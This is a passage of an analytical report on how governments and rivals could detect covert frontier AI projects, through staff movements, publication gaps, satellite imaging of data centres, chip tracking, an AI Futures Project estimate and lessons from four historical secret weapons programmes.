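American researchers can change employers more freely. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those who left took what they remembered with them. The same research found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way (Fortune, 2025).

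Anthropic may therefore have learned more about its rivals than they learned about it. The direction of these moves does not show that it had better models, since people also change jobs for pay or because they prefer a company's values. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that Anthropic's apparently principled stance has helped it attract candidates.

Departing staff sometimes disclose facts that no outside measurement could reveal. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had promised work on this problem 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023. Rivals thus learned something about how the company divided its chips, although from someone who was leaving over a disagreement.

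Open letters are usually less specific. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. They did not disclose any of that information in the letter.

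Staff warnings can also reach the public as rumours. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, which some staff linked to a project called Q*. Reuters had not seen the letter, and other reporting disputed that the board had received it. Reuters later identified Q* as the earlier name of a reasoning project, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The rumour gave rivals about ten months' notice of a research direction, but no reliable measure of how well it worked.

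### Papers, patents and silence

Research papers are often the most detailed public source on a developer's methods, but readers can misinterpret their figures. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A rival who used the smaller figure to judge the size of DeepSeek's programme would have greatly underestimated it.

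Rivals see patents late, because patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the earliest filing. At the yearly rate of improvement mentioned earlier, training methods would be about five times as efficient by then. A patent also doesn't show that the company uses the invention, and a company that prefers secrecy can choose not to apply.

Conference programmes show who is working on which subject, and for whom. If well-known researchers stop attending and publishing, they may have moved to secret work, as American nuclear physicists did during the Second World War. But researchers also miss conferences for ordinary reasons, such as not getting a visa.

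Such a silence is more informative when the group normally publishes often. If its papers appear at random, at an average of one a month, the chance of seeing none in a given three-month period is about 5%, so the gap would deserve attention. If the group averages one paper every three months, the chance is about 37%, and the same gap would mean very little.

Commercial secrecy has made silence harder to interpret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training computation from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. When an industry publishes less, one company's silence is weak evidence of a covert project. The evidence would be stronger if specialists in one subject stopped publishing at the same time while their colleagues elsewhere continued.

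### Tracking where researchers work

Some proposals for international AI agreements would have governments monitor researchers' employment, because a covert project needs scarce experts, whose absence from public life may be noticeable even if the building they work in looks ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found this measure in two. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both, so they provide less independent support for the idea than two proposals with different lead authors would.

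An example with invented figures shows what such monitoring could detect. Suppose a government follows 1,000 specialists, and 5% of them drop out of sight each year for ordinary reasons, such as illness or joining a start-up that has not announced itself. The number would average 50 a year and, by chance, vary between about 36 and 64 in most years. A covert project that hired 30 of the specialists would raise the expected total to 80, which should stand out, but one that hired ten would raise it only to 60, which is within the normal range.

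Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A company could also move its own researchers onto a secret project, and employment records would show nothing unusual. Someone would have to ask the researchers what they were working on. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI development.

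## Tests and estimates of whether a large AI project could be hidden

Investigators can interview researchers only once they suspect a particular company or institute. To find a covert project without a lead, they would have to pick out a few buildings from a huge number of ordinary ones, and might have to check every large building in a region. Epoch AI looks for the cooling equipment that distinguishes AI data centres, but it usually has a lead before it starts looking.

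### A test on satellite images

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW, but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Detection could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, because the largest data centre that the classifier missed was 3.2 MW and the sample had none between those sizes. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

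The classifier's perfect score on sites above 10 MW is hard to judge because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many such sites were in the sample. If there were 20, a classifier that detects only 86% of such sites on average would still find all 20 about 5% of the time.

They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which could matter more than the misses in a search of a whole country. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are covert AI data centres, and a classifier finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent buildings, or 100 for each covert data centre. A team that needed a day for each site would take nearly three years to visit them all. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag ten innocent buildings for each covert one.

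Some of the suspected sites would be real data centres that are not part of a hidden AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70% confidence, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably too low because it leaves out many in-house and Chinese sites. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Even if a classifier correctly recognised all of these as computing sites, investigators would still have to find out what each one is for.

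### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how easily a searcher could find facilities of four sizes, with and without active concealment by the owner. They assume about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, slightly less than the figure used earlier.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | No concealment | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
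| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant on a very large scale | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site can't be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | A hidden site can't be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container | Not detectable by its appearance | Not detectable by its appearance |

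The rating for 10,000 H100-equivalents depends mainly on Clymer's test, but the physical features of such a facility also support it. A facility of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has the cooling equipment of a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual.

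This feature is too common to identify a data centre on its own, because 3% of 100,000 small buildings would still be 3,000. Many of those have small rooftop units rather than the tall ground-level arrays that a 10 MW site would use, so there should be fewer close matches.

Cooling equipment becomes ordinary once a computing facility is as small as 1,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of 100 can use outdoor units similar to the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

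Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others, while a data centre's demand stays fairly flat. A utility can notice a constant 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. At 100 kW, a data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized customers.

The column on active concealment is the least certain. Clymer did not test his classifier against owners who were trying to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not investigate this part of their analysis enough. They add that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed methods. The table shows roughly what public methods can do, and a state with better sensors might find smaller sites.

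### What an undetected site could do

A facility near the limit of detection is worrying only if it can do something important. Several proposals for international agreements limit the total number of calculations in a training run, and it is possible to work out how long a site of 10,000 H100s would need to reach each limit:

Days needed = total calculations ÷ (chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × 86,400)

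Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ calculations, the next at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. If each chip can do a quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second and training uses 40% of this capacity, the site, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably, would reach the first limit in about three days, the second in about a month and the third in nearly eight years. It could therefore break either of the two stricter rules, but would be far too slow to break the looser ones.

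Some of the proposals also require governments to monitor clusters too small to be banned. One would cover clusters as small as 16 H100s, far smaller than satellites could be expected to find. Such a rule could work for chips whose location governments already know, but governments couldn't rely on satellites to find hidden ones.

The detection limit will become less useful as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 in just over two years. A project that is hard to hide now would then fit in a facility about the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find.

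Better chips have a similar effect. A 10 MW site can run about 7,700 H100s at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip. It would have the computing capacity of about 11,600 H100s if it matched the capacity per megawatt of the first cluster at Colossus 2, and about 22,900 if it used the hardware that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. If the detection limit stays at 10 MW, the capacity that could go undetected at a single site will triple.

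### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart think tracking AI chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and a government that knows where they all are doesn't need to recognise the buildings. Advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites, also make it less useful to look only for very large data centres.

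The first step is to establish where the chips are at a given moment. A government could declare its chips and let inspectors count them, or monitors could record new ones as they leave the factory. The second step is to make sure they stay where they are, for instance with security cameras.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a reply arrives two thousandths of a second after the question, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal had to go both ways. Using several servers can narrow the area. This works only if the digital key that identifies the chip stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

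Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it feasible to track new chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If every new chip were tracked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

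For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million worldwide, of which 15.7 million, or 78%, had been traced to their owners by Epoch AI. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

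This bound is loose. If the count is in H100-equivalents, like Epoch AI's other totals, a million would nearly match Colossus 2's computing capacity in June 2026. A site that large would be hard to hide, so physical evidence already rules out most of what the bound allows. Chip accounting is more useful for bounding the combined size of several smaller sites, each of which satellites might miss.

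The bound could also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Some smuggled chips may be among those without a known owner, but others had a legitimate buyer on paper and could be among the 15.7 million. A government could also move chips out of a data centre it owned without changing the list of owners, so inspectors would have to count the chips in the building to detect the move.

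### Combining detection methods

No single method has to find every covert project if other methods can catch the ones it misses. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the ways of finding hidden capacity into eight types. Scher and Thiergart's proposals include all of them except aerial surveillance. A 2025 proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues includes five: satellites, aircraft, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, and other human sources.

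An example with invented figures shows why a combination helps. Suppose that satellites would find 50% of covert projects, human sources 40% and financial records 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss a project is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so together they would find 79%. An observer who began with a 10% probability that a covert project existed, and found nothing, could lower it to about 2%.

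Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because an owner who is careful about buildings is probably careful about staff and money too. Suppose that half of covert projects are careless and half are careful, with these chances of detection:

| Method | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Human sources | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Financial records | 50% | 10% | 30% |
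| All three combined | 97% | 35% | 66% |

Each method finds the same share of projects as before, but the combination now finds 66% instead of 79%. Careful projects make up about 96% of those that remain undetected. A state that has caught several careless smugglers therefore shouldn't assume it would catch a well-run government project at the same rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent, but the two methods would raise many of the same false alarms. A cryptocurrency mine or ordinary data centre has both unusual cooling and a constant power load because it is full of computers, so power records would clear few of those that a satellite search had flagged. If the errors were unrelated and each method wrongly flagged 1% of the 100,000 buildings, both methods would flag only about ten innocent buildings.

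A third method would help most if it did not rely on heat or electricity. A whistleblower or a purchase record could show that a suspect building contains AI chips, which cooling towers and a high electricity bill cannot. Intercepted internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to a site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one.

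Investigators also have to decide how much evidence justifies an inspection. In the first example, inspecting every building that at least one method flagged would catch 79% of covert projects. Waiting until satellites and human sources both pointed to the same site would mean fewer wasted visits, but would catch only 20%.

Some detection methods need the other government's help. Power monitoring requires records from its utilities, and surveillance aircraft require access to its airspace. Satellites are especially valuable when a state refuses to cooperate because they can observe it without such help. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another state's AI computing capacity without its cooperation.

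### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, comes with the most ambitious public estimate of how much a state could hide. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move their chips to data centres that both can monitor. The estimate appears in a supplement on covert projects, which covers the chips that are not moved to those data centres.

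The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario, summarised the estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would control new chips through the few companies that design and make them. Most existing chips would be in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters expect these methods to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan similarly puts about 99% of AI computing capacity in large data centres that governments could declare.

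These figures are much higher than what outsiders have achieved. Epoch AI had traced 78% of chips to an owner, and its list of data centres covered an estimated 46% of working capacity in December 2026. The forecasters assume that two governments cooperate, open their companies' records and send inspectors. Their 98.5% is therefore an untested estimate of what an agreement could achieve.

The supplement's main estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The forecasters think, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might strongly suspect a project long before they had such evidence, and could ask for an inspection.

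The scenario itself gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. This is much less than 1.5% of the total:

| Figure | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All untracked chips | 1.5% | 3,000,000 |
| Top of the range for Chinese diversion | 1.4% | 2,800,000 |
| Median estimate for Chinese diversion | 0.75% | 1,500,000 |
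| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the range for Chinese diversion | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 1.5% covers every chip that the tracing misses, whoever has it, and a secret Chinese project would be unlikely to obtain them all. The 500,000 is the size of one project in one version of the scenario. It is within the forecasters' range for Chinese diversion, but only a third of their median.

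The 1.5% may also refer to China's chips rather than the world's. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and later to China's alone. If China had 15% of the 200 million chips, 1.5% of its share would be 450,000, close to the scenario's figure; if it had 9%, the result would be 270,000. Anyone quoting the 1.5% should state which total it refers to, because the two readings differ by a factor of seven to eleven.

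A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be large by 2026 standards, with about six times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus and a quarter of the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025. It would need almost 220 MW of IT power at the projected efficiency of Google's Omaha site. If all the chips were in one place, the site would be far above the minimum size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually detect, and it would be difficult to conceal even if it were designed to avoid detection.

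The forecasters worry less about such a project because it would be small compared with everyone else's. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the covert project has. If the project had the full hidden 1.5%, or 3 million, the ratio would fall to about 33 to 1. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a project of that size would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

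This result depends on how quickly useful ideas, which leak more easily than chips, reach the covert project. The scenario therefore relies on monitored computing capacity for most progress and restricts improvements in algorithms. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued that once both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could secretly run very powerful AI. A 0.25% share might then be enough.

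A covert project that needs ten years would have only a 20% chance of staying secret that long if its chance of exposure were 15% a year. But if half of such projects faced a 25% chance each year and the other half 5%, about 33% would stay secret for the decade, even though the average risk at the start was the same. The forecasters think a project of the scenario's size would very probably be found. Their near-certainty that it would be found by 2040 also depends on technology that is not yet available, including reliable lie detectors.

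The day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained about the estimate. He thought further work could significantly improve the analysis and identify more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

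## Four secret weapons programmes and what rivals learned of them

No covert AI project has come to light, so nobody can check forecasts like these against a real one. The nearest evidence comes from secret weapons programmes whose records are now at least partly public. The four states below hid different things. The United States hid almost everything about its atomic bomb project. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of a network of laboratories, Syria hid the purpose of a building in the desert, and India hid the date of a nuclear test.

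### The Manhattan Project

The United States Army took charge of the American atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Its main sites were the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Oak Ridge drew roughly 300 MW by 1945, about a third of the IT power at Colossus 2 in June 2026. That was about 1% of American electricity generation, which averaged about 31 GW, though popular accounts often put the share at a seventh.

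Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were making, because managers told each of them only what they needed to know for their job. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of materials, some of which the project did not need. A few stories got through anyway. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a secret town in New Mexico and named Robert Oppenheimer as the scientist in charge, but there is no sign that Germany drew any conclusions from it.

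Germany could not photograph Tennessee from the air, and it had no known agent inside the plants. It also had a poor idea of what to look for. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept their own project small. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, hidden microphones in an English country house recorded captured German physicists discussing the news. Several, including Werner Heisenberg, at first doubted that the bomb was atomic.

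The Allies made the opposite mistake of fearing that Germany was ahead. They learned how little it had done only in late 1944, when an American team captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Secrecy can therefore lead rivals to overestimate a programme as well as overlook it.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from missing journal articles, without help from spies, that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was an army lieutenant in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a nuclear weapon too. American physicists had been holding back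 papers on nuclear fission since 1940.

Scientists had published about 100 papers on fission in 1939, or roughly eight a month. If papers appeared at random at that rate, the chance of a month with none would be about 1 in 3,000, so Flyorov could rule out coincidence. He could less easily rule out that the physicists had moved to other war work, as many had moved to radar. But he knew that fission might make a bomb possible, which gave him a reason to favour the explanation that they were secretly working on one. He could not learn from the missing papers how large the project was, where it was or how far it had got.

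The story probably gives his letter too much credit. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first Soviet intelligence reports of British and American work on a bomb to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, so the Kremlin already had better information than Flyorov when he wrote. His inference is still a good example of what an outsider can learn from silence, because he reached the right conclusion without knowing about the reports.

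Soviet agents later supplied information that was not in the journals. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested one. The Soviet Union closely copied that design for its first bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flyorov was present when it exploded on 29 August 1949.

The Americans knew much less about the Soviet project. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test.

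The United States hid the Manhattan Project from Germany for three years, until it chose to announce the result. It never kept the project similarly secret from the Soviet Union, which knew of the Western allies' interest in a bomb before the army took over the work.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines, medicines and other microbiological products. Biopreparat did make such products, but its institutes also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

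The civilian cover was convincing because the equipment had civilian uses. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, looks much the same whether it contains a vaccine strain or a weapon. A foreign analyst could have known the location and size of every Biopreparat plant without learning what it was for. Staff received different explanations, so some believed the work was purely civilian, others believed it was a defence against foreign biological weapons, and a smaller group knew the truth.

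An accident nearly exposed the wider weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a laboratory there, which belonged to the army rather than to Biopreparat. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible because anthrax does spread that way. Independent researchers reached the city only in 1992 and found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day, which contaminated meat could not explain.

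Biopreparat itself remained hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev the following year. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied that the work was offensive. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

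The Soviet Union had therefore hidden Biopreparat's purpose from the West for about 15 years, although Western governments suspected for much of that time that the Soviets were developing biological weapons somewhere. Sharper satellite images would not have helped much, because the West needed someone who knew what was in the fermenters.

A defector's word alone is not enough. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one Iraqi exile, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. The evidence on Biopreparat was much better because Pasechnik and Alibek had both held senior posts and left separately, their accounts broadly agreed, and foreign specialists had seen some of the sites. Some experts still doubt Alibek's more dramatic claims about what the scientists achieved.

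### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site American officials called Al Kibar. Seven months later, unnamed officials explained to reporters how the United States had concluded that the building was a nuclear reactor. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes how the United States reached that conclusion gradually.

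| Date | New evidence | What American analysts could now say |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Contacts between senior Syrians and North Korean nuclear staff, probably going back to 1997 | The two countries were cooperating on something |
| 2003 | The identities of the people involved | The cooperation was probably nuclear |
| 2005 | Reports of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region | Roughly where it was |
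| 2005–06 | A search of satellite images | A large unidentified building stood near the river |
| Spring 2007 | Dozens of photographs taken on the ground, many inside the building | It was a reactor |
| August 2007 | Completed pump house and pipeline | It could start at any time, though testing would probably take weeks or months |

After completing the main reactor hall, Syria disguised it with thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid an outline similar to that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The site lay in a canyon behind an earth mound. Analysts saw none of the massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling systems they expected at a reactor. The only sharp satellite images in the American archive were taken after the exterior was complete, so analysts could not look back at the uncovered hall.

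The photographs from the ground settled the question because they were taken at different stages of construction and showed the reactor vessel, its steel liner and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts checked the location by matching windows, doors, ducts and holes in the walls with the satellite images. The officials did not say who had taken the photographs or how the United States had acquired them.

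Even then, the officials' confidence varied. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, and medium confidence at the time of the attack that North Koreans had helped build it. They believed it was for nuclear weapons, but with only low confidence, because they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a nearby plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. When a reporter asked where the reactor's fuel would come from, they had no answer they could share.

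Syria tried to remove the evidence. Workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins, often worked at night and demolished what was left on 10 October 2007. The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures inside, whose layout matched the photographs.

Syria said the building had been a military site unconnected with nuclear work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, tested this claim in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria had told inspectors that the pumps beside the river supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about 5 km away, but satellite images showed no connection between the two until Syria laid a new pipe after the bombing. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a reactor producing 25 MW of heat, and a missile building would not have needed them.

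Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium at the site. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. It concluded the building was "very likely" a reactor. It could not draw conclusions about three other places allegedly linked to the reactor, because Syria had not let inspectors in.

Those doubts lasted until after the fall of the Assad government. In July 2026 the new Syrian government disclosed undeclared nuclear material and invited inspectors to see it. Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that inspectors found several tons of natural uranium metal outside Damascus and large quantities of graphite elsewhere. The IAEA then established that Syria had failed to declare the reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store, according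 to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The fuel plant is a possible answer to the reporter's question from 2008.

*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called the reactor's design very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons. This new evidence makes the American judgement of the reactor's purpose more likely to be right, although a suitable reactor doesn't prove that Syria had designed a bomb.

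Syria kept the reactor's purpose secret for about six years of construction, and the details of its fuel supply for another 19. According to Ya Libnan, Israel and the United States had been watching one of the remaining sites closely for two years. But although they had known since 2007 that the reactor would need fuel, inspectors could not examine the uranium until Syria had a government that wanted the inspection.

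### India's nuclear tests

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so nobody doubted in the 1990s that it could test another. The secret was whether and when it would. The United States monitored India's desert test site at Pokhran with satellites, and in late 1995 analysts saw what looked like preparations for a test.

Burr (2013) published government messages that show how hard the images were to read. Analysts were watching cables that might connect instruments to an underground bomb. The cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle. One message described the picture as "clear as mud". At another drilling site, analysts saw many trucks and people, and what was probably a satellite television truck.

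In December 1995, without waiting for certainty, the American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned him against a test. The *New York Times* reported the preparations the same month. By 24 January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau had correctly judged a test unlikely. Its forecast depended on knowledge of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, who it thought would typically let scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

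In March 1998 a new government took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), whose manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". In August 1996, while in opposition, Vajpayee had privately asked the American ambassador what would happen if India began underground tests, and the embassy took this to mean that he favoured them.

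India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and American intelligence gave no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that Indian leaders had told American visitors they were unlikely to act hastily and were carrying out a full review of security policy. Apparently only a few ministers and senior officials knew of the plan to test, so some of those who gave these assurances may have been sincere.

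Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the failure, blamed an assumption shared by policymakers and analysts that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones. They assumed that a party might promise nuclear weapons during an election but would drop the idea once in office because of the economic cost. A CIA paper of 13 April 1998, published in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent, but India conducted nuclear tests four weeks later.

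The review also found that the United States collected far more images than its analysts could examine. Jeremiah said that one analyst regularly covered the test site. After the tests, his team put ten analysts on the problem for about five days, and they pieced together signs that something might have been happening, but they already knew that the tests had taken place. Pokhran had been active for years, so analysts before the 1998 tests would have had to recognise that this particular activity was unusual.

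An example with invented figures shows why the political judgement mattered so much. Suppose the activity would be visible 90% of the time in the month before a test, and 30% of the time in any other month. The likelihood ratio is then 3. An analyst who thought the new government had a 2% chance of testing in the next month would raise that to about 6% after seeing the activity. An analyst who took the manifesto seriously and started from 20% would raise it to about 43%, which might have been enough to get more analysts and satellite time.

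India also hid its preparations much better than in 1995. Burr attributes this partly to what India had learned from earlier episodes, including the one in 1995. The United States had shown India a photograph, which revealed something about what American satellites could see. Jeremiah still thought that American intelligence had probably helped to avert a test in 1995–96, so using it may have been worthwhile despite what it revealed.

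Burr calls the Indian effort in 1998 a deception campaign, but Jeremiah described it as effective denial and doubted reports that India had staged preparations for a missile test as a diversion. There is stronger evidence that India hid its work at the test site than that it planned to mislead American analysts with false activity. The reassuring statements by Indian leaders were misleading, whether or not everyone who made them knew it.

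US intelligence had failed in much the same way before India's 1974 test. National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* reports that State Department analysts had predicted in 1972 that India could prepare an underground test without detection. Yet reporting fell off in the 20 months before the test. Richelson calls the official explanations for the two failures "strikingly similar". Understanding the first failure did not prevent the second, even though a 1975 memo had recommended making sure that specialists examine the satellite images that analysts request.

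India's tests revealed its new capability, but outsiders still disagreed about how powerful it was. India claimed a total yield of slightly over 55 kilotons for the three tests on 11 May, but some Western scientists estimated only 10 to 15. Foreign seismic stations did not register the two tests that India announced for 13 May.

### Comparing the four

| Programme | What the owner hid | From whom | For how long | How rivals found out |
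|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Existence, scale and purpose | Germany, Japan and the public; the Soviet Union found out early | About three years | The United States announced it; Soviet agents had reported it from inside |
| Biopreparat | Purpose | Western governments and many of its own staff | About 15 years | A senior scientist defected |
| Al Kibar | Purpose | Foreign governments and inspectors | About six years, and 25 for the fuel supply | Photographs from inside the building; later, a new government |
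| India's 1998 tests | Timing | Foreign governments and much of India's own | At most about seven weeks | India carried out the tests |

The durations are not directly comparable, because a government hiding a date only has to hide it until that date arrives. India kept its secret completely but briefly, while Syria kept its secret for years as American analysts gradually came closer to uncovering it.

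Outsiders found it easier to see that something existed than to learn what it was for. Satellites found the building at Al Kibar about a year or two before anyone could identify it, and Biopreparat's plants were also visible. People or documents from inside the programmes were decisive for Soviet knowledge of the Manhattan Project and for outsiders' knowledge of Biopreparat and Al Kibar.

Satellites were still important. They drew attention to India's preparations in 1995 in time for the United States to object. At Al Kibar, analysts used satellite images to authenticate the photographs, which could otherwise have come from another building or country.

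In these cases, the number of employees does not predict how long a secret lasted. Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff, stayed hidden much longer than Al Kibar, which was a single site. The number of people who understood the whole purpose, and whether they could leave, probably mattered more. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel abroad, and Pasechnik defected on one of his permitted trips. Four cases are too few to separate these effects, particularly as rivals also looked harder for some programmes than for others.

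### The programmes missing from the record

All four cases are on record because the secret eventually came out. Historians can study only the programmes that were exposed, so their sample is biased and cannot show what share of programmes stay secret.

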